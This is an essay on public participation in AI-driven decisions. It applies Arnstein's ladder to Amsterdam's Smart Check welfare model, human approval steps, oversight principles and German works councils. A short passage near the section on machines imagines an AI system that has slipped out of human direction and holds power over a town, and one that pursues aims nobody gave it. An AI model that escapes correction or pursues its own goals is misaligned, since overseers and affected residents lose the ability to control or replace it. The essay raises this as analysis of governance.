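The Spanish residents and the French citizens mostly asked their governments to do something, while an advisory council in Amsterdam asked the city to stop. Officials there treated two parts of the council's advice very differently.

Smart Check was a machine-learning model designed to spot errors and possible fraud in Amsterdam's welfare applications. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and described its development in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A caseworker reads each application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's screening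 by giving each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and the number of addresses on file. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and save €2.4 million a year.

The city consulted widely. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the plan, but the Participation Council did not. The council consisted of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups, and advised the city on welfare and work. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 and answered questions, but the council remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

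In March 2022 the Participation Council formally advised the city to end the experiment. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, later told the journalists, "Everyone was against it." According to a project page on the research website openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that the model treated age as a sign of possible fraud, that the city was using personal data without enough democratic control, and that the intrusion was disproportionate to the problem. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

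In response to the detailed criticism, the developers removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and reduced the number of variables overall. But the project continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it and thought there was "too much emotion in that group".

A first test in May 2022 showed that the council had reason to worry, as the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant if they had a non-Western nationality. The team corrected this by changing how much weight the model gave to different past cases. In spring 2023 the city began a pilot that eventually covered almost 1,600 live applications, and a human also reviewed each one. Members of the elected city council learned of the plan only in March. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council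 rather than asking it to vote.

The two accounts disagree about how well the pilot went. The journalists report that Smart Check flagged more applicants than intended, was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. According to the project page, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Both agree that the project ended because the city could not show that the model did not discriminate.

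De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city council agreed with his decision the following April. By then the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

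The project page credits the Participation Council with a "crucial role". That is fair about the choice of variables. The council's role in the final decision is much less clear, because 20 months passed between its advice and the alderman's announcement, and what changed in between was that the city had the pilot's results. The council may have helped make discrimination the issue on which the city judged the model. The project might also have ended the same way if the council had never met. In November 2023 the city had a second recommendation to stop, from Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had been advising it on the project.

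The council did not get what it most wanted, either. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Ending Smart Check left the old system in place, although the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

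### Public input to AI systems

Amsterdam at least asked the people its model would score about the whole project. Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that most projects consulted people only about particular features of a system, and few gave them control over the main design decisions.

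For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked for AI developers and three outside experts. They concluded that participation in these firms "confers no decision-making power to participants" and has little lasting effect. It was expensive and depended on scattered individuals, and companies had no incentive to publish what they had done. Some staff also worried about exploiting the people they consulted. Twelve interviews is a small sample, but the researchers had chosen many of the interviewees for their interest in the subject, so any bias should be in favor of participation.

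Groves and colleagues point out that a developer of a general-purpose AI model may not know who will use it or for what, so it is hard to decide whom to ask and what to ask them. Model Cities did not have this difficulty, because residents of the Hill neighbourhood in New Haven knew which streets the plan would affect.

Some large developers have since consulted the public anyway. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one of the principles, on the rights of disabled people, to those it used for its Claude 3 models. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective Alignment*, for which it had asked more than 1,000 people in different countries how its models should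 behave. It compared their answers with its written rules and changed some, but not all, of the rules that differed. These consultations had real effects, and both companies published enough for outsiders to compare the public's views with the companies' own. But the companies kept the right to decide which views to adopt, which is how Arnstein defines placation.

More recent work suggests that outsiders often cannot tell whether participation had any effect. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, examined the documents of four AI projects in urban planning, one of which had collected more than 42,000 image annotations. The documents mostly described participation in general terms and rarely connected a contribution to a change in the system. Mushkani counted anything ambiguous as missing, so some contributions may have had effects that nobody wrote down,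 though the contributors could not have proved it.

Mushkani's remedy is a public ledger that links each contribution to the change it led to. Developers would also turn complaints into tests and rerun them on every new version, so that an update could not undo an earlier concession unnoticed. Community representatives could hold "vouchers" entitling them to pause some of the system's functions, giving them a limited veto. So far this is a design, and no city has shown that it works.

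People who are consulted may notice the limits of their influence before anyone measures them. In *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) interviewed ten members of a European newsroom about the arrival of AI tools and found a "perception gap" between formal opportunities to take part and the conditions that would make participation worthwhile. The journalists cared less about efficiency than about keeping control of editorial choices, whether somebody would remain accountable, and whether the organisation would treat participation as work or add it to their existing load. Sorrentino and colleagues also point out that newsrooms usually comment on the surface of a tool, while outside suppliers choose the training data and the model's objectives.

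### Is power the only good of participation?

All this evidence rests on the assumption that participation should give people power over the result. Arnstein's critics dispute that assumption, and some of their arguments are strong.

Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum made the best-known attack on Arnstein's ladder in *The Snakes and Ladders of User Involvement* (2006), an article on health care. They argued that Arnstein confused means with ends by treating the transfer of power as the only measure of success. A hospital may consult patients to find out why they miss appointments, or what it is like to wait six hours on a trolley. Because patients know things that doctors do not, consulting them can improve the service even if the hospital keeps control. Some patients do not want control. They may want to be closely involved in one decision, give a brief opinion on another and leave a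 third to the staff, but on a single ladder the last two look like failures.

Tritter and McCallum also complained that the ladder has no way to slide down, unlike the board game snakes and ladders, which gave their article its title. A group that gains full control may ignore minorities, or may lack the money and skills to run what it now controls. They preferred the image of a mosaic, in which many kinds of involvement fit together, to a ladder with one top rung.

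The political scientist Archon Fung, in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006), called the ladder useful but objected that it mixes description with approval, since an arrangement that gives citizens more influence is not necessarily better. Fung separated three features of participation: who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority their conclusions carry. The French convention and a typical public hearing are both advisory, and Arnstein's ladder puts them close together. They are far apart in Fung's scheme because the convention's members were chosen by lot and had months to study and argue, while a hearing usually attracts people who feel strongly and gives each of them a few minutes.

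Sorrentino and colleagues reject a single ladder as well. They use a grid that records how much influence people have and where they have it, from one person's use of a tool to the whole organisation's policy. A journalist might have complete control over how she uses an AI system for her own articles but no say in whether the newspaper buys it.

Other writers defend advice as a legitimate role, because a government answers to all its voters while an advisory group answers to few people or none. Giraudet and colleagues cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who calls citizens' assemblies with too much power "democratic shortcuts" that bypass everyone who did not take part. On this view, officials can fairly reject advice after considering it. Font and colleagues accept that officials may have sound reasons to reject or change a proposal, and say that explaining the decision publicly then becomes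 crucial. The International Association for Public Participation, a professional body, includes such an explanation in its own scale, under which an organisation that consults people promises to tell them how their input influenced the decision.

Arnstein answered Daniel Patrick Moynihan's view that city councils already represent the community with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York. The district had 450,000 residents, about as many as Cincinnati, but only one high school, and it received no urban renewal money in the first 15 years of that programme. Its residents could vote in city elections like everybody else. When an elected body has neglected a group for that long, its promise to consider the group's advice offers little reassurance.

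Fung's objection is harder to answer, and it seems right to accept it. The ladder ranks power, so people who want to know whether a process was fair, well informed or representative need other measures. These qualities can also affect power. In the Spanish results, councils were more likely to carry out proposals from processes with good information and facilitators. But these qualities do not replace power. The French citizens had excellent conditions for discussion, and the government still decided which of their measures to keep.

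Tritter and McCallum are right that advice can improve a service without a transfer of power. Their argument works best when the two sides want the same thing, as when patients and doctors both want shorter waits. Welfare claimants and fraud investigators may disagree about what a good system would be, and better communication will not resolve that disagreement.

### What Denver's planners did not know

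Critics sometimes overlook Arnstein's concession that informing people can be the most important first step towards real participation, and that asking for their opinions can be a legitimate step too. She objected to officials who stop there. She also included a successful example under consultation, straight after the show of hands in New Haven.

Because local shopkeepers charged residents high prices, planners for the Denver Model Cities programme concluded that the residents "badly needed consumer education". The residents explained that the shopkeepers overcharged but also sold on credit, gave advice, and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who would cash a welfare or salary cheque. The residents had nowhere else to borrow money. The planners and residents agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions instead.

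According to Arnstein's account, the residents had no veto and no majority on any board, and the planners could have ignored them. The consultation worked because the residents had information that the planners lacked, and because both sides wanted to make life cheaper for the neighbourhood, so the planners could drop a programme without giving up their aim. Arnstein heard the story from the technical director of the Denver programme, so her account may be slightly biased in the planners' favour.

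In Amsterdam, the developers responded in the same way to the objection about age. They too wanted a model that did not discriminate, and the Participation Council had told them how to get closer to one. They reacted quite differently to the advice to stop, which would have meant giving up that aim. The Spanish figures show the same pattern on a larger scale, with residents much more successful when officials already agreed with them.

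Advice can be useful even without power behind it when it corrects a mistake that the powerholder wants to correct. It becomes placation when the adviser disagrees about the goal and the powerholder uses the adviser's presence, or a few small concessions, to avoid dealing with the disagreement. The same committee can serve either purpose at different times. To tell which is happening, we have to look at how the powerholder responds to unwelcome advice. Officials who are consulting honestly might still reject it, but they would explain why to the people concerned while there was still time to change the decision.

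Arnstein argued that how much a placated group can get depends on the quality of its technical help and how well the community has organised to press its priorities. Good organisation makes advice riskier to ignore, and Groot Wassink's remark about other parties suggests that a politician can feel that risk even when no rule requires him to listen.

### Commenting on an AI-made decision

Suppose the residents' council in the invented town loses its vote on the budget and may only comment on the AI system's draft. The draft closes the swimming pool on Monday mornings because hardly anyone buys a ticket then. The council points out that a school for disabled children uses the pool then and does not need tickets. The AI system confirms this and keeps the pool open. The same thing happened in Denver, and an AI system might well be better at responding to comments than the planners were, since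 it can read all of them and has no professional pride to protect.

The council then says that it would rather pay higher taxes than lose a branch library. This is a disagreement about what the town should value, not a correction of a mistake, and the AI system has no reason to adopt the council's view unless its instructions require it to. If the mayor told the system to keep taxes down, the library will close however well the council argues. The council needs to reach the mayor, which it can't do through a comment form that goes only to the AI system.

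A right to comment is worth more when the town attaches some conditions to it:

- The council sees the main alternatives and their costs, so that it does not end up like the women who asked for playgrounds because they had never heard of the health insurance.
- It comments before the mayor and the AI system have settled the main choices.
- A person with the authority to change the budget answers its main objections in public.
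- The town keeps a record of which comments changed the draft and which did not.
- The town sets aside part of the budget in advance for the council to allocate, as in the Spanish participatory budgets.

The last condition goes beyond consultation because the council would then decide something. The others leave the council on the tokenism rungs, but they make it harder for the mayor to ignore it without anyone noticing.

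The duty to answer needs particular care when an AI system drafts the replies. A considered response used to take an official's time, so it gave residents some evidence that someone had thought about their objection. An AI system can write a courteous, well-argued reply to each of 10,000 comments in an afternoon without changing a single figure. The number of accepted comments is not much better evidence, because most may be small corrections like the one about the pool. A more informative measure would be how often the town did something that its AI system or the mayor had at first opposed.

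Even under good conditions, people who may only comment cannot stop the decision, so the town should not say they approved it. The journalists Sorrentino and colleagues interviewed were wary of participation that gave them more responsibility without more influence. If the library closes after the residents' council argued against the closure, the mayor should not be able to tell voters that the residents took part in the decision.

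## Who is the citizen and who holds power when an AI system decides

Arnstein's ladder divides people into citizens, who want a say in a decision, and powerholders, who can grant or withhold it. In a Model Cities neighbourhood, people knew roughly who was in each group. The division is less obvious when an AI system writes the draft. The invented town has residents, a residents' council, a mayor, a company that supplies the AI system, and the system itself. We need to know which of these are the citizens before we can say that the approval step gives citizens power.

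### From "a human" to "the people"

People who defend approval steps often say that a human approves every decision, so people keep power. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. No decision takes effect unless the approver agrees to it.
2. The approver can therefore stop any decision.
3. Being able to stop decisions gives the approver power over the outcome.
4. The approver uses this power on behalf of the people whom the decisions affect.
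5. Those people therefore have power over the outcome.

The second and third steps can fail in practice, because an approver may be too rushed to stop anything or may find that a refusal achieves nothing. Even if both steps hold, the conclusion does not follow without the fourth, which the short version of the argument leaves out. This omission is easy to miss because every human is one of the people. But if the mayor's own budget officer approves the town's budget, the residents gain no power, even though a human approved it.

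*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) notes that more than forty government policies in the United States require human involvement in automated decisions. It argues that regulators often put a human into the process without deciding what the human is for. It lists nine kinds of role the human could have, such as correcting errors, taking responsibility and slowing the process down, but representing the people affected is not among them.

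Arnstein criticized officials who gave board seats to "hand-picked" poor people who were not accountable to a constituency in the community. Her complaint provides two tests for any approver: who chose them, and who can hold them accountable for what they approve.

### Five kinds of approver

| Approver | Who chooses the approver | Who can call the approver to account |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of the powerholder | The powerholder | The powerholder |
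| Paying user | The user, by signing up | Nobody, unless other people are affected and can complain or sue |
| Expert | An employer or a public authority | Professional bodies and higher courts |
| Randomly chosen citizen | A lottery | Usually nobody |
| Elected body | The voters | The voters, at the next election |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent at a lender that proposes to freeze customers' accounts, and an employee who reviews three hundred of its proposals a day. The customers did not choose this reviewer and cannot dismiss them. A conscientious reviewer may still save some customers from a mistake, but only as long as the lender wants its staff to spend time on that.

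The argument from approval works best for a paying user. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a holiday and then approves the booking needs no representative, because the person approving the decision is also the person it affects. This changes when the decision affects someone else. When a landlord approves an AI agent's shortlist of tenants, the landlord is the powerholder and the applicants are in the position of Arnstein's citizens.

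Experts are harder to assess by Arnstein's standard. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers courts that use AI systems to support their decisions, and describes a judge who reviews each output and can override, disregard or defer to it. Neither side in a case can choose this judge or vote them out, and a fair trial depends on that. Judges answer to the law instead, through appeals and the duty to give reasons. Doctors answer to professional bodies. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that for some tasks a named person must bear responsibility "not as oversight but as the accountable principal", and that a diagnosis signed by a doctor is a different social act from the same diagnosis produced by an algorithm. This may be a good reason to want an expert's signature, but the signature protects patients and defendants through professional duty and does not give them power over the decision.

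A lottery chose the members of the French climate convention, so nobody in the government hand-picked them. But a random sample can closely resemble the public without being accountable to it. Voters could not remove a convention member who ignored them, and the members' role ended when the work was over.

Only the elected body passes both tests, and even then the voters may not be the people most affected. Residents of Bedford-Stuyvesant could vote and were still neglected. If the town's AI-drafted budget cuts the pool hours that a school for disabled children uses, an elected council answers mainly to taxpayers who never go there. Without repeated elections, a body's claim to speak for people also weakens, as it did for the residents' organisation in Philadelphia. The town's voters would also need a record of what each council member approved, because they cannot hold anyone to account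 for a line in a draft that the whole council passed without discussion.

### The moral crumple zone

An approver who has little control over a decision may still get most of the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

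One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline. The presidential commission found faults throughout the plant's management, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

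The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, were closer to an approver's position. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, and the crew failed to recover from a stall. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Much of the American coverage focused on the pilots. Elish points to an American aviation rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. The rule has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over most of the flying.

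Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish gives two reasons why the technicians were not blamed. The public heard about the accidents almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the fault, and the technicians could tell something was wrong only from patients' complaints of pain.

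Elish wrote about operators in emergencies and public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, so her cases do not prove that people who approve budgets or loans will be blamed in the same way. But an approver seems easier to blame, because their signature is on the decision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for failing to notice that a medical chatbot has recommended medicines a patient should not take. Legal responsibility, however, often stays with the organisation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that under European and Indian data protection law the lender answers for the frozen accounts, whoever approved the freezes, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of a badly designed process.

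Giving the approver fewer dangerous choices only partly solves the problem. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a human who oversees a drone and takes control if it is about to crash. Software that blocks the most dangerous manoeuvres makes a crash less likely, but it also weakens the link between the overseer's actions and the result, and in extreme cases makes the overseer a scapegoat. The town would face a similar problem if its AI system let the council choose only from three ready-made budgets. This might prevent a reckless budget, but the council would have to defend a choice that the system had already narrowed.

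Such a council could be very convenient for a mayor, who can tell residents angry about a library closing that their own representatives voted for it. The residents may then vote out the council at the next election, which satisfies the rule that representatives should answer to a constituency. But accountability helps residents only if the people they hold accountable could have decided differently, and the new council will receive a draft from the same AI system with the same instructions.

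### Laux's democratic design for oversight

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, has proposed six principles intended to give people better reasons to rely on human oversight of AI. He wrote while European lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, whose draft said that oversight should be effective but gave little guidance on how to achieve this. Laux starts from the suspicion that overseers may lack the skill for the job or have the wrong incentives. Democracies use fixed terms, courts and divided powers to guard against similar problems with politicians, and Laux adapts these methods to oversight.

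- Justification. A public body gives reasons for using an AI system and evidence that its overseers can do their work.
- Periodical mandates. Outside auditors rotate, so that they do not depend on pleasing one company to get more work.
- Collective decisions. Several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bias or self-interest to determine the result.
- Limited competence of institutions. No single oversight body controls everything, and others can check it.
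- Justiciability and accountability. People whom a decision harms can complain, appeal or go to court.
- Transparency. The public can find out whether the human involvement is real and how well the overseers perform.

The principles can conflict. For example, rotation makes auditors more independent but may remove them just as they become good at the job. Group decisions also need careful rules. The draft Act would have required at least two people to confirm a match made by certain systems that identify people from their faces or bodies. Laux thinks a third person would be necessary if the aim is better judgement, because two are almost always too few to gain anything from pooling their views.

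Laux also separates overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect from those who review it afterwards. An approver belongs to the first group. So, in a sense, do the developers who set the threshold at which a bank's software rejects a payment, since their choice affects every later case. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a later paper, also warns against looking only at the person at the end of the process, and finds that the Act does too little about how a system's design and the setting in which it is used lead people to rely on it too much.

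These principles would make the mayor's budget officer a better overseer by requiring the officer to show competence, share the decision with colleagues and face appeals from residents. But although Laux borrows democracy's safeguards against bad officials, residents would still have no part in choosing the officer. This doesn't defeat his aim, which was trustworthy oversight rather than citizen power, but a town that followed all six principles could still be on one of Arnstein's tokenism rungs.

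### Ladders rebuilt for AI

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) adapt Arnstein's ladder in *Position*, which argues for a "Right to AI" that would let communities shape the goals, data and rules of the AI systems that affect them. Their ladder has four tiers. On the lowest, people are consumers who can at most fill in a survey. On the second, private companies take in some feedback but keep control. On the third, governments set the rules and may consult the public. On the fourth, citizens have considerable authority through bodies such as data trusts, which hold data on a community's behalf, and assemblies that oversee how organisations use AI.

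This version usefully states who the powerholder is, which Arnstein could assume was city hall. But it mixes up who is in charge with how much power residents have. The middle tiers depend on whether a company or a government is in charge, and a government can be in charge without giving residents any power. Amsterdam's welfare model would belong on the third tier even though the city's advisory council could not stop it. Most of Arnstein's own examples, from manipulation to partnership, would also belong there.

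Mushkani and colleagues compared nine participatory projects and found that many shared knowledge rather than power. One of the more ambitious was WeBuildAI, in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations together designed an algorithm for allocating donations. When researchers tested it on past data, the algorithm gave more than human staff had to organisations in poorer areas with less access to food. Participants said they understood and trusted the process more. They had influenced the rule that produced every later allocation, which someone approving allocations one at a time could not do.

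*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Université de Montréal, applies the right to AI to streets and public spaces. It turns that right into duties for city governments, including disclosure, documentation and a way to contest decisions. Groups called "deliberative cells" would oversee the systems, and contracts with suppliers would include terms for updating, recommissioning or ending a system. Arnstein's ladder ranks the power citizens have at one moment. These terms add time to it, because a city that must recommission its AI system has to reopen the decision later.

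The thesis also records disagreement instead of averaging it away. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped build a set of 37,710 comparisons between pictures of public spaces, which Mushkani used to adjust an image-generating model. In a later workshop, residents compared the adjusted model with the original in 2,100 judgements. They preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Mushkani treats the large number of neutral judgements as a sign that the city should not let the model settle the question, whereas an ordinary summary would report a clear win for the adjusted model. However, the workshop measured preferences about pictures and did not test whether a city would give up any power.

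*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) presents a version of the ladder with three rungs: informedness, consent and agency. People need enough information to decide whether to take part, then a real chance to agree or refuse without pressure, and then the capacity to shape the outcome. Each rung requires the ones below it, so informing people, which Arnstein classed as tokenism, is here the basis for both consent and agency.

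An approval step fits this three-rung ladder unusually well. The right to say yes or no is consent, the middle rung, and it counts only if the approver is informed. An approver who receives the town's budget on the morning of the vote would not be informed enough to reach that rung. The top rung is the ability to change the draft. The ladder's weakness is that it describes one person's relationship with an AI system, while a town must have one budget for everybody, including those who refuse consent.

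Ajmani and colleagues focused mainly on people who affect or are affected by AI systems without any direct contract with them. They interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, a small group chosen for its variety. They also cite cases where such people had no approval step and refused in other ways. Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, and volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit made more than 8,000 forums private to protest the company's data deals with AI firms.

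| Version | What it ranks | Where the residents' council would stand |
|---|---|---|
| Arnstein | Citizens' power over the outcome | Anywhere from rung 1 to rung 6, depending on its other rights |
| Mushkani and colleagues | Who controls the AI system | Third tier, because the town government runs the system |
| Mushkani | No new ranking, but duties that a city owes its residents | Stronger if the town must regularly recommission the system |
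| Ajmani and colleagues | Each person's information, consent and agency | Second rung, if it has enough information |

### When the other party is a machine

A sceptic could object that none of these ladders should apply to an AI system. Arnstein described a struggle in which one group had power that another wanted. City officials had careers, budgets and voters to protect, and they lost something when residents gained a majority on a board. The sceptic would say that an AI system that drafts a budget is a tool, so asking whether residents share power with it makes no more sense than asking whether they share power with a spreadsheet.

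The usual reply is that the powerholder is whoever owns or operates the system. The mayor told the AI system to keep taxes down, the supplier chose its default settings, and its developers decided what it should count as a good budget. When the council argues about the draft, it is arguing with them. This seems right for most systems in use, and it shows why treating the draft as neutral is a mistake. A mayor who wants to close a library, for example, has a reason to present the closure as the result of a calculation.

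The reply works less well if no human still directs the system. Suppose the mayor who wrote the instructions retired fifteen years ago, and later mayors left the instructions unchanged because the budgets were sensible. The supplier has closed, the town has no budget staff, and every year a draft arrives and the council approves it.

If the present mayor can still rewrite the instructions, the mayor is the powerholder but is not using the power. Residents can campaign for a change or vote for somebody who promises one. But if nobody knows how to change the system without breaking it, and the town can no longer write a budget without it, then nobody can replace its draft budget. In that case the system occupies the powerholder's place, whether or not it wants anything, and the mayor is one of the have-nots along with the residents.

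Arnstein's ladder can still measure how much the townspeople can change, but her advice on climbing it is much less useful because it assumes an opponent with something to lose. Residents in Philadelphia gained power by threatening to embarrass a city that wanted federal money. An AI system has no election or grant to lose, so the townspeople have nothing to threaten. Negotiation is also doubtful, because partnership depends on ground rules that neither side can change alone, and the townspeople would need a way to check that the system was following them. The right to replace the system or rewrite its instructions therefore matters more here than the right to approve each draft.

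The sceptic's objection would fail completely if an AI system pursued aims that nobody had given it. The system would then be a rival to the residents after all, and they could not assume that its drafts reflected even the wishes of a mayor they disliked.

### German works councils

Employees in Germany have a much stronger approval right over some AI systems than a single human reviewer has. They exercise it through works councils, which the employees of a workplace elect by secret ballot, normally every four years. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the *Works Constitution Act* (official English translation, Gesetze im Internet), an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

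In practice it is enough that a device could be used for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the rule covers a great deal of AI. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from an employers' association, accepts that employers regularly need the council's agreement for AI systems. The law firm CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot writing the minutes of a meeting. The minutes show who said what, so they make each participant's behaviour traceable by technical means.

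Suppose an employer wants to introduce such an assistant. The process would run roughly as follows.

1. The employer tells the council about the plan in good time.
2. The council studies it and can call in an outside expert at the employer's expense.
3. The two sides negotiate an agreement, which might say who can read the minutes and for how long the employer may keep them.
4. If they cannot agree, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and both agree on an impartial chair. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one.
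5. The committee votes. The chair abstains at first and votes only if there is a tie after further discussion. The committee's ruling replaces the agreement, though a court can overturn it if the committee has exceeded its discretion.

An employer that goes ahead without agreement risks a court order to stop, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A council can also claim the right over an AI system that was running before the workplace had a council. Another firm, Freshfields, points out that councils with this kind of right can usually also demand that the employer introduce a measure, and can take that demand to the committee. They are therefore not limited to accepting or refusing the employer's drafts.

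The arrangement fits Arnstein's partnership rung well. The council has an organised base, leaders who face re-election, and members who do their council work in paid time. A statute sets the ground rules, and the employer cannot change it alone. In Philadelphia the mayor settled any dispute that mediation could not, while in a German company the neutral chair of a committee casts the deciding vote. Neither side has the final say, so the committee can approve an AI system that the council opposed.

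The council has a right to an expert, but it normally has to show that it needs one, and the employer can dispute this. Since an amendment in mid-2021, the law has assumed that an expert is necessary if the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The amendment is one of three mentions of AI that JD Supra lists in the Act. The council must still agree with the employer on who the expert is and what the work will cost, so the right falls slightly short of Arnstein's condition that a group should hire and fire its own technicians.

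The right protects employees against monitoring but does not give them a general vote on whether the company should use AI. Customers and people who live near the factory do not have this right, and neither do many employees. Only 7% of workplaces had a works council, according to a study by an employer-friendly institute cited in a dpa news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*. These workplaces are mostly large, but their councils cover only one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996.

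### ChatGPT in Hamburg and the reform dispute of 2026

The labour court in Hamburg set another limit in January 2024. An employer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT at work and published guidelines for it, and a works council asked the court to stop this until the two sides had reached an agreement. The court refused because the employees used ChatGPT in a web browser through private accounts, so the employer could not see what they typed or monitor them. The decision fits the purpose of the right, but it also means that an employer can, without the council's agreement, introduce a tool that changes everyone's work, as long as the employer cannot access the records. A company that runs an AI system on its own accounts would find this argument much harder to make.

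Employers want wider changes. On 2 July 2026 the German government presented a package of 34 economic measures, one of which would speed up the introduction of software and AI systems. Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, reports that the government did not want to fundamentally question co-determination. The government planned to work out the details with unions and employers first.

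The main employers' federation, the BDA, made its own demands in September. It wants employers to be able to make provisional decisions in especially urgent cases without the council's consent or a ruling from the conciliation committee. Its president, Rainer Dulger, said that works councils should represent employees' interests but were not "co-managers". The federation complains that slow procedures hold up new equipment and cause companies to lose orders. Delay does real harm, and a council can use it to extract concessions that have little to do with monitoring.

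But the proposal would turn an approval step into a review after the system is in use. Employees might work under a new AI system for months before the committee ruled on it, and the employer would have much less reason to compromise in the meantime. The Philadelphia residents were in a similar position when they won their first appeal.

IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, answered the employers the next day. Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026) reports that the union argued that works councils protect employees' health and rights, and that the government should strengthen them. In December, the employers and the trade union confederation DGB agreed on a joint position about the opportunities of AI for the economy, but still not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

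## What a power to refuse is worth: who drafts and what follows a no

An approver with a veto chooses between the drafter's proposal and whatever happens after a refusal (the fallback), and usually controls neither. Whoever decides what comes to a vote can influence the result without voting, an advantage that economists and political scientists call agenda control. They have studied it mainly in local votes on school budgets and in the American president's veto of bills. Most of the reasoning also applies when the drafter is an AI system.

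### The town budget on a line

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, set out the standard model. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a single budget, which local voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law determines what the schools get. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the official wants the largest budget that will pass, though the motive may be a sincere belief that the schools need the money rather than greed.

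In a simple version, every possible budget is a point on a line. The approver has a favourite point, *m*, and likes other budgets less the further they are from it. The fallback is another point, *r*. The approver therefore accepts a proposal *x* if it is no further from *m* than the fallback is:

|*x* − *m*| ≤ |*r* − *m*|

The drafter knows this and proposes whichever acceptable budget is closest to its own favourite.

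Suppose the residents' council in the invented town wants to spend 50 million, while the AI system's instructions lead it to aim for 90 million. If the council refuses the system's proposal, the town gets only 20 million. The council will accept anything from 20 to 80 million, so the system proposes 80 million. The council likes this no better than a refusal, since 80 million is as far above its preferred budget as 20 million is below it, but it approves because we assume that an approver says yes in a tie.

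Other fallbacks give very different results. The last column of the table shows how much closer the budget is to what the council wants than the 90 million budget it would get without a veto.

| Fallback | What the council accepts | Result | What the veto gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | Nothing |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 50 | Only 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 |

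The council has the same legal right to refuse in every row. With a fallback of zero, a refusal would shut down every service in town, so the council accepts whatever the system proposes. A fallback of 70 is too generous, because the system can keep the town there by not proposing anything lower.

If the council's members agreed and could amend the draft, they would change the total to 50 million and approve that, whatever the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal show that a group whose members can keep proposing alternatives may never settle on one, because a different majority can form against each. They see an advantage in having a single drafter, because the process then always reaches a decision and takes few resources.

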